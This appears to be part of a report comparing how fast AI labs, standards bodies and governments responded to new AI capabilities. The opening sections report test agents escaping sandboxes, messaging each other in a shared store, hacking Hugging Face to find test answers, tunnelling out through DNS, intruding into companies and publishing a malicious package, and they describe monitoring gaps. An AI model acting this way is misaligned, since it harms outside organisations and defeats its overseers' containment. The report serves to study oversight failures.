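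Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by August, both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first.

### Slow detection at OpenAI

Labs were much slower to notice what their models did during testing. Labs test a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into practice targets inside a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off from the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a test.

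OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an unusually detailed timeline. Axios adds the 27 June alert, citing a technical report that OpenAI published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first sign |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store | 0 |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet; an internal team notices such activity in late May | 14 |
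| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | 46 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the store stops working | 54 |
| 8 July | OpenAI rebuilds the store; agents regain internet access | 57 |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers | 60 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | 65 |
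| 19 July | A second alert; OpenAI starts stopping the tests | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 69 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | 70 |

OpenAI took about two weeks, 54 days or 68 days to recognize the problem, depending on what counts as recognition. An internal team saw the forbidden activity after about two weeks, but the people who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance. There was a formal incident after 54 days, but OpenAI was then treating the problem as a broken and insecure service, not as a failure to contain its models. The 68-day figure is the fairest measure of how long the company as a whole took to understand enough to act.

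Most press accounts measure the response time from a later date. Tom's Hardware counted ten days from the break-in to OpenAI's admission. That is reasonable from Hugging Face's point of view, but it leaves out the two months in which OpenAI could have prevented the attack. The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the break-in. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

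OpenAI had tools for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had by then improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is little evidence of how well they would detect an unfamiliar incident.

OpenAI also changed its rules for responders, who are now expected to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, staff could let a suspicious test continue. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors, which may explain why the company had not applied it everywhere before.

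### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure of an incident prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. It stopped all hacking tests that day, and by the next day it had identified three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The earliest case dated from April. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had mistakenly left an internet connection open, although the models had been told they had none.

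The review took a day to find what had gone unnoticed for about three months, so the evidence was not hard to recognise. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of transcripts after tests, and its monitoring largely missed tests run by outside firms. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. By contrast, when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, the store's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it.

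The first search missed a case. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of tests with internet access, which included a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The incident had gone undetected for six to eight months. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

| Incident | Occurred | Lab discovered it | Lab disclosed or confirmed it | Tests or training stopped |
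|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–12 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | From 19 July |
| OpenAI, chatbot access | 20 September | By 25 September | 25 September | By 25 September |
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 23 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | September | 23 July, before discovery |
| Google | May | Unclear | September | Unclear |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Unclear |

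According to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026), Google confirmed its case after The Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May. Irregular had run that test too. The confirmation came about four months after the intrusions, but Google may have known about them for much of that time, so detection took at most about four months. Meta disclosed its case two weeks after OpenAI did, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full account.

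Anthropic also took longer to understand its incidents than to find them. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed that the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Those problems take much longer to fix, because correcting a model's tendencies requires changes to its training, whereas fixing an internet connection takes hours.

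### How long did the pauses last?

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. TechSpot complained that OpenAI never said when the slowdown started. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, dates it to late July. If that is right, the pause began within about ten days of OpenAI's discovery and had probably ended before the public heard of it.

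On 20 September, 33 days after the announcement, an agent in a sealed environment got past the improved defences by using the service that translates web addresses to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September, along with a second pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future.

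Training resumed on 1 October, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, which implies that it began on the day of the escape, while counting from the announcement gives six days. The longer figure is more likely, since an OpenAI manager wrote when the news came out that the most capable models "remained" stopped. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders had reason to think that training was still suspended.

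Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out, and it fixed the flaws they found. Earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most of those cases have no published dates for when the activity happened and when it was discovered, so the Hugging Face timeline may not be typical.

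Anthropic's pause was harder still to follow from outside. On 19 August, Axios reported that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training for several weeks after the July incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, counts it as the second leading lab to reveal such a step. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the disclosure, so the pause was probably still under way, or had only just ended, when Anthropic commented on OpenAI's.

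## How quickly did standards bodies respond?

Standards bodies published their main AI documents between two months and almost four years after ChatGPT's launch. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework came first, but NIST had planned its release a year before ChatGPT appeared, so it wasn't a response to the chatbot. Documents written specifically for language models or agents took seven to twenty months.

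### How a standard is made

A technical standard is an agreed text on how to make, test or manage something. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* divides the work of developing one into proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication and later review. Whoever proposes a standard first has to show that it is needed. Experts then write a draft, members comment and vote on it, and the experts revise it until enough members agree.

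In the EU, the European Commission then checks whether the finished standard matches the law and, if it does, lists it in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows a listed standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume the company complies with the part of the law that the standard covers.

Voting and commenting on an international standard can take much less time than the project is allowed. ISO and IEC jointly publish international standards on information technology. Their rules (ISO/IEC (2026)) normally allow 12 weeks for the vote on a proposal, at least 8 for comments on a committee's draft, and 12 for the vote on the enquiry draft, which goes to all national members. With the minimum comment period, these add up to 32 weeks, a little over seven months. But a project has 36 months to reach the final approval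 stage before it is cancelled automatically, and it can get one extension of up to 12 months. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a course by Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, lists up to 24 of the 36 months for reaching the enquiry draft, and gives nine months as the best case for the whole process.

Most of the time therefore goes into drafting and settling disagreements. Committees must respond to every comment, and if a meeting ends without agreement, another draft follows. The rules define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest. Opponents have no veto, but the committee's leaders must hear them and try to resolve their objections.

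### Two texts begun before ChatGPT

The US Congress ordered NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in the defence act for fiscal year 2021, according to *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST asked the public for information on 29 July 2021, then held three workshops and issued a concept paper and two drafts. It released the framework on 26 January 2023 (NIST, 2021), 18 months after the request and 57 days after ChatGPT's launch.

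The 57-day figure is as misleading as the 41-day figure for China's deep synthesis rules, because NIST was already aiming to release the framework in early 2023 when it published the concept paper in December 2021 (NIST, 2021). Counting from the GPT-3 paper gives 973 days, but nothing suggests that GPT-3 prompted the framework either.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, was also well advanced. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* dates the start of the project to 26 August 2020, the draft for comment to 9 November 2022 and publication to 18 December 2023. ChatGPT came out three weeks after that draft. British commenters had until 2 January 2023, so they could have brought up ChatGPT, but by then 859 of the project's 1,209 days had passed. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2023) is dated 22 September 2023, six months after the release of GPT-4.

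Both documents describe a general process in which an organisation identifies the risks of its AI systems, decides who is responsible for them, keeps records and improves its controls. This process applies to chatbots as well as credit-scoring systems, so ChatGPT didn't make either document obsolete. But they offered little help to a company that wanted to stop a chatbot from inventing facts.

### NIST's profile for generative AI

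NIST addressed that gap on 26 July 2024, 604 days after ChatGPT's launch, by publishing a supplement to the framework called the Generative AI Profile. Unlike the framework, the profile deals directly with what the new models can do. It covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including confidently stated falsehoods and help with making chemical or biological weapons, and suggests actions against them.

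NIST announced a working group on generative AI in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. An executive order of 30 October 2023 gave it 270 days to produce a generative AI supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published the supplement on the last day, 604 days after ChatGPT's release. More than half of those 604 days had passed before the order.

NIST finished the profile nine months after the order. The framework had taken twice as long from its request for information. Building on a structure that people had already agreed on probably saved time, though the fixed deadline may have mattered just as much.

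### The EU's missed deadlines

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards were due in April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline. In June the Commission extended it to August 2025, although Euronews (2025) had reported in April that the standards would not be ready until 2026. The two bodies missed the August deadline as well.

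Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert, blames the delay on the complexity of the work, the difficulty of reaching consensus and the Commission's wish for standards in areas with no established practice. The committee is also very large, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries, according to Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. But long delays are common in European standards for simpler products too, so AI's novelty explains only part of the delay in AI standards. The revision of the EU's cement standard has taken more than a decade, by Smith's account.

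CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip its final vote if the enquiry vote was positive. The new target was the last quarter of 2026.

The backlog also held up other work. On 30 September 2025 the technical board stopped registering AI proposals that had no direct link to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The pause was to last until the committee had finished the enquiries and dealt with the comments. Coding agents became much more reliable two months later, and anyone wanting a separate European standard for them then would have had to wait.

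The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, which covers quality management for companies that provide AI systems. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). CEN and CENELEC approved it in June (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*), and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal listed it (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). That was 41 months after the Commission's request, and 29 of those months passed before the enquiry opened.

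Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still missing when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) made the large claim that EN 18286, a quality management standard, "changes everything". The lack of those other standards was one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is an example of how far behind the others are. The project began on 9 April 2024, according to DIN, Germany's standards body. The enquiry opened 25 months later in Finland, on 10 May 2026 (SFS (2026)), and ran until 11 November in Germany (DIN (2026)). The draft requires companies to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level is acceptable, so even the finished standard will leave that central question to them.

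By October 2026, only one standard, EN 18286, gave a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, credits the committee with 18 published standards and 35 in development, but the 18 include a report on environmental sustainability and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

None of this was a response to general-purpose models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for them and pointed companies to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. The wait for a European standard for ChatGPT-like models had therefore lasted almost 47 months and was still continuing.

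### Guidance on agents

NIST began its work on AI agents in early 2026. In January it requested information on how to secure them, with comments due on 9 March, and it also sought comments by 2 April on a concept paper about agents' identity (deadlines from Pillsbury, 2026). On 17 February it launched a wider programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its three parts: industry standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity.

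The launch came about nine months after Claude Code's general release and three months after agents became much more reliable. It counts only as recognition, because NIST had not yet written the guidelines. The AI Risk Management Framework was at the same stage in July 2021. If the new guidelines take as long as the framework did, those based on the January request would appear around July 2027.

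OWASP, a non-profit organisation whose volunteers publish lists of security risks in software, was faster. It released its first list for applications built on language models on 1 August 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. The top entry was prompt injection, which, by Wedd's account, researchers had documented in September 2022. On 9 December 2025 the OWASP GenAI Security Project published a list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025), to which more than 100 people contributed. It covers risks including attackers hijacking an agent, misuse of its tools and abuse of its access rights. OWASP published this list before NIST asked its first questions about securing agents.

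OWASP published its agent list earlier mainly because it had started work by late 2024, when coding agents were still unreliable. The list followed more than a year of research, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *OWASP Releases First Top 10 List Targeting Security Risks* (2025). That may not be much less than the 18 months NIST spent on its framework.

The table gives the lag from ChatGPT's launch or, for agents, from Claude Code's general release. The last column lists the main new models OpenAI released during the work, as a rough count of model generations.

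| Document | Work began or was requested | Published | Lag in months | Written for the new capability? | OpenAI models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | July 2021 | 26 January 2023 | 2 | No, general | GPT-3.5 |
| OWASP list for language models | Spring 2023 | 1 August 2023 | 8 | Yes | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | August 2020 | 18 December 2023 | 13 | No, general | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
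| NIST Generative AI Profile | June 2023 | 26 July 2024 | 20 | Yes | GPT-4o |
| EN 18286 | May 2023 | 14 October 2026 (legal effect) | 46 | No, general | At least GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 |
| OWASP list for agents | Late 2024 | 9 December 2025 | 7 | Yes | o3, GPT-5 |
| NIST agent initiative | January 2026 | 17 February 2026 (launch only) | 9 | Yes, but no guidelines at launch | Not applicable |

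### Is consensus worth the wait?

The case for consensus is strongest where a standard has legal force. A mistake in EN 18286 could let companies across the EU claim compliance with the law while running a poor system, whereas a mistake in an OWASP list misleads its readers until the next edition. Broad committees are more likely to catch such errors, and companies may be more willing to adopt rules they or their competitors helped write.

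The EU's shortcuts carry risks. If a standard skips its final vote, CEN-CENELEC will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version, so it may publish a text with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned of serious unintended consequences. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho also asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

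Smith points out that the Commission asked for AI standards where there was no established practice to record. A common defence of slow standards, that they record practices people have already tested, is therefore less convincing for AI. Where no established practice exists, waiting improves a standard only if someone tests methods in the meantime. By contrast, a co-leader of the agent list told the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) that the list's guidance was based on real attacks.

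Late standards also cost companies money. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European developers of AI applications for *European AI Standards* (2025), and call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the AI Act. Without them, a company has to show compliance in some other way, which Smith describes as more complex and costly. In their rules, ISO and IEC tell committees to cancel or change a project if companies are likely to have adopted an alternative by the time it is done. A committee that can't settle every technical issue in time may publish an interim document, called a technical specification, while it works towards agreement.

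Delay does more harm when a standard is specific. A general process like ISO/IEC 42001's can remain usable through several generations of models, but it gives companies little guidance on any one of them. A list of attacks on agents is more useful at first but becomes outdated sooner. Standards bodies generally review their texts at least once every five years, and the AI Standards Hub expects AI standards to need more frequent updates. Five years is too long for a list of attacks, since ChatGPT is only four years old.

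NIST's combination of a slow general framework and a faster supplement seems better than trying to settle everything in one set of standards. It would work even better if NIST started each supplement sooner. That would shorten the lag without weakening consensus, because it takes no time away from comments or votes.

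## How quickly did legislators and governments make rules?

Governments began responding to ChatGPT at about the same time but finished years apart. Italy's data protection authority acted 120 days after ChatGPT's release, China had rules in force after 258 days, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply after 976 days. The United States issued an executive order after 334 days and revoked it less than 15 months later.

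Authorities in three countries acted on 11 April 2023. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, told OpenAI what it had to change before ChatGPT could return, and the US Commerce Department asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. OpenAI met the main Italian conditions within three weeks, and the Chinese rules came into force four months after the draft. The US consultation led to a report but no binding rule.

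| Authority | First formal step | Days after launch | Main action | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's Garante | Inquiry, between 20 and 30 March 2023 | 110–120 | Order against OpenAI, 30 March 2023 | 120 |
| China | Draft measures, 11 April 2023 | 132 | Measures in force, 15 August 2023 | 258 |
| US federal government | Request for comments, 11 April 2023 | 132 | Executive Order 14110, 30 October 2023 | 334 |
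| EU | Parliament committees' vote, 11 May 2023 | 162 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, 2 August 2025 | 976 |

The first steps came within about eight weeks of one another, but the main actions were more than two years apart. Almost all of the difference in total lag therefore arose after the institutions had recognized the jump in capability.

### What Italy's order changed

The Garante's order of 30 March made OpenAI block Italian users, but the conditions it set on 11 April had more lasting effects. OpenAI had until the end of the month to explain how it used personal data, let people object to its use for training, and ask users their age. It restored access on 28 April, 29 days after the order, with a new privacy notice, an objection form and an age check. On 25 April, it had also let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which kept those conversations out of training.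 The timing suggests the order had some influence on that change, though OpenAI might have made it anyway.

None of this changed what the model could do. Data protection law would have given the Garante much weaker grounds to act if the problem had been that the model helped people with hacking or biological weapons.

Other European regulators were slower than the Garante. On 13 April 2023, the EU's data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. It published its first report in May 2024, and the report contained preliminary views, not orders.

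### China's rules before and after ChatGPT

China's deep synthesis rules, issued five days before ChatGPT's launch, required providers to label generated content that could mislead people and to verify their users' identities. *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) presents them as a striking example of how quickly AI rules become obsolete. After the launch, people spoke of "generative AI", a term the rules did not use, and the regulator soon replaced its own terminology.

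China's 2023 generative AI measures built on its earlier deep synthesis rules by requiring providers to label images and videos as those rules specify.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, took comments on its draft of the new measures until 10 May 2023. It approved the text at a meeting on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed, and issued it with six other agencies in July. Neuillé dates the measures' adoption to May, while most records give 10 July.

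Those three months still left time for substantial corrections to the draft. It would have required training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. The final version requires effective measures to improve the quality of the data and the accuracy of the output. It also exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

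Under the measures, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Baidu, a Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and tested it with invited users. After receiving approval, it opened the service to everyone on 31 August, 16 days after the measures came into force. The wait for approval probably delayed wide use in China by some months, though Baidu may also have needed the time to improve the product.

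The measures had little effect on ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not offer in mainland China. The country's 258-day lag is therefore the time it took to regulate similar Chinese products.

### How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had no provisions for general-purpose models, and this gap "haunted" negotiators in the last weeks of their talks, according to Verfassungsblog. But they had noticed it before ChatGPT was released. A compromise text of November 2021 mentioned general-purpose AI, and the position national governments adopted on 6 December 2022 had a separate part on it.

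That position came six days after ChatGPT's launch but was drafted before it. Under it, the Commission would have decided later how the rules for high-risk systems applied to general-purpose ones. The European Parliament's position is a better sign of what ChatGPT changed. In May 2023, two of its committees backed specific duties for "foundation models", their term for general-purpose models, and the full Parliament followed on 14 June.

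The dispute then moved to whether such duties should be binding. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, and companies lobbied to keep foundation models out of the Act. Negotiators reached agreement on 8 December 2023 and kept binding duties.

By then, 373 days had passed since ChatGPT's launch. Another 237 passed before the Act came into force, and 366 more before the duties for general-purpose models applied. So the EU took longer to complete and phase in the rules than to agree on them.

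Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A model counts as one of the most capable by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

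The Act's duties had limited force at first. The Act gave the Commission power to fine developers of general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. For a model like GPT-4, that deadline is more than four years after its release in March 2023.

The negotiators also considered how to make later updates faster. According to Verfassungsblog, the Commission's proposal would have let it add uses of AI to the high-risk list only in areas the Act already named, such as law enforcement. Parliament wanted to let it add new areas too, without a new law. The final Act mostly kept the narrower version. But for general-purpose models, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by itself, subject to objections from Parliament or national governments. The EU could therefore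 respond to a future jump much faster than it did to ChatGPT, if the existing duties suit the new capability.

### Postponing the high-risk rules

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Its part on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). That part took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, compared with 1,198 for the AI Act.

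The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring and policing by 16 months. These rules had been due to start six days later, on 2 August 2026, and will now start on 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machines, were delayed by a year to 2 August 2028.

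The postponement shows that a date printed in a law is an unreliable end point for measuring a response lag. A researcher who collected the data in June 2026 would have recorded August 2026 for the high-risk rules, at least 16 months too early for most of them. A response should count as complete only once its duties have begun.

The delay did not affect the main duties for general-purpose models, which had applied for almost a year. It mattered more for the older kinds of AI that had prompted the 2021 proposal, such as software that ranks job applicants.

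### A faster ban on "nudification"

The same package contained a ban that took effect much sooner. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act prohibits AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI amendments.

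The Commission's November proposal did not include the ban. In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok, the social network X's chatbot, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images on a large scale. Lawmakers then added the ban to amendments already moving through Parliament. The ban began to apply about eleven months after the Grok images caused a public outcry and 128 days after the package came into force.

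The new provisions, quoted in Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, cover selling, supplying or using a system that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban also applies to more than specialised apps. Providers must build adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, into a system before placing it on the EU market, according to Kitson (2026), *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

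This was fast for an EU law if the count starts with the Grok images, but the EU was slow to respond to the underlying capability. The ban took about seven and a half years from June 2019, when an app called DeepNude was already undressing women in photographs. It took 51 months from August 2022, when Stable Diffusion's weights became public and made such images much easier to produce.

The EU's ban on AI nudification had little effect at first. A day after it began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the websites' operators had known the date for months. Many people also already have the weights of image generators on their computers, and a ban on supplying them can do little about those copies.

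A second grace period ended on the same day, so generative AI systems that were on the EU market before 2 August 2026 now have to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read, or face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, as Jarovsky notes. China's deep synthesis rules have required labels since January 2023, almost 47 months earlier, though the technical requirements differ.

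### Executive Order 14110

In July 2023, 233 days after ChatGPT's launch, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release and share information about risks. The White House relied on such promises until President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023.

The order went further by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had reached that level when Biden signed the order, so the duty applied only to future systems. The order also gave government agencies dozens of tasks, and NIST produced its Generative AI Profile to meet one of the order's deadlines.

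In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reporting regular and permanent, but had not finished it by the end of Biden's term. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It had been in force for 448 days.

The 334-day lag is accurate for this case, but it doesn't show whether the response lasted. After the revocation, 498 days passed before the next executive order that gave the government a part in reviewing new models. A comparison of the US and the EU therefore needs the date each response ended as well as the date it began. The EU took almost three times as long to respond, but its duties for general-purpose models were still in force in December 2026. Some results of the American order, including NIST's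 profile, also remained after it was revoked.

### Letters about open-weight models

Members of Congress reacted to open-weight releases sooner than the executive did, but mostly by writing letters.

| Release | Response | Date | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | Representative Anna Eshoo writes to the White House | 20 September 2022 | 29 |
| LLaMA, leaked about 3 March 2023 | Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley write to Meta | 6 June 2023 | 95 |
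| | Executive Order 14110 requests a study | 30 October 2023 | 241 |
| | Commerce Department publishes the study | 30 July 2024 | 515 |
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | Italy's Garante restricts DeepSeek's service | 30 January 2025 | 10 |
| | Texas bans the app on state government devices | 31 January 2025 | 11 |

Eshoo urged the White House to consider using export controls to restrict the release of unsafe models, because people were using Stable Diffusion to make violent and sexual images of real people. No such controls followed. Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta how it had assessed the risks of LLaMA before distributing it. Six weeks after their letter, Meta released Llama 2, this time with weights openly available for most commercial uses. The letters are evidence that some legislators recognized the risks, but they had no visible effect on later releases.

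The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that had asked the questions of April 2023, published the 2024 study 17 months after the LLaMA leak. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds for concern and be ready to act if models crossed them.

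That decision may have been right, since the models of 2024 had done little of the damage people feared. But NTIA's plan depended on the government to keep monitoring the models, and the order that had requested the study remained in force for less than six months afterward.

DeepSeek R1 drew faster responses because governments could treat it as a foreign app. The Garante asked where the company sent Italians' data and found its answers inadequate. Its order restricted the app and website, but anyone could still download the weights. The Texas ban protected government data but did not affect what others could do with the model. These responses took about ten days, but they addressed only features that R1 shared with any Chinese app. They did not address the fact that nobody could withdraw R1, which was what had made its release a capability jump.

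The AI Act exempts developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence from some of the documentation duties, unless the model is among the most capable.

### State laws and the time from proposal to enactment

State legislatures passed the first US laws on generative AI. They considered nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, by Neuillé's count. Utah's law took effect on 1 May 2024, 17 months after ChatGPT's launch, and requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. Colorado passed a broader law against discrimination by AI in May 2024, but later postponed its start date.

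California took longer to regulate the most capable models. Legislators introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to test such models before release, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. Its successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and came into force on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. The law was already in force when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but it did not require the company to restrict the model.

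SB 53 took 265 days from introduction to signature. It is also reasonable to count from SB 1047, which began the effort, and that gives 600 days.

| Measure | Proposed | Enacted | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 90 |
| US Take It Down Act | 16 January 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 123 |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | 19 November 2025 | 27 July 2026 (in force) | 250 |
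| California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 265 |
| US Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act | 29 July 2021 | 17 October 2022 | 445 |
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 1,149 |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Counting from the earlier version that senators introduced in June 2024, it took 335 days to become law. Lawmakers moved fairly quickly on both this act and the EU's nudification ban, which addressed harms that already had identifiable victims.

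The longer American intervals come from Hung and colleagues' study of 684 federal documents, which gives three examples. The flood-forecasting measure took 664 days. The act in the table, which sets up AI training for government purchasing staff, took 445 days. A section on updating systems and processes, in an act against human trafficking, took 435 days.

These examples are poor evidence of how fast Congress responds to capability jumps. The training act became law six weeks before ChatGPT's launch, and neither it nor the trafficking measure concerns a dangerous AI capability. Hung and colleagues mention the intervals only in passing and give no median.

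These intervals also have an upper limit. Bills in the US Congress lapse at the end of each two-year term, and their supporters must then reintroduce them. If researchers count from the latest introduction, no federal bill can take much longer than two years, however long its supporters have been trying. The maximum of 664 days is close to that limit. If Congress debates a subject through several terms, the real delay could be far longer than any figure in the data.

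Hung and colleagues compare these delays with the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which was under 100 days. At that pace, a bill that took 445 days would have spanned at least four releases. The comparison is fair for rules about a specific ability, but it matters less for a law like SB 53, whose duties apply to each new model.

Many of the documents also contain little that a developer could follow. Of the 684 documents, 123 mention dangerous capabilities such as hacking or deception, and 40 of those describe measures in any detail. Only nine mention risks from several AI agents acting together, and one does so in detail. An AI model classified the documents, so the counts may be slightly off. But so few are detailed that the time from proposal to enactment will often measure how long it took to pass a text that changed very little.

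### The order after Mythos

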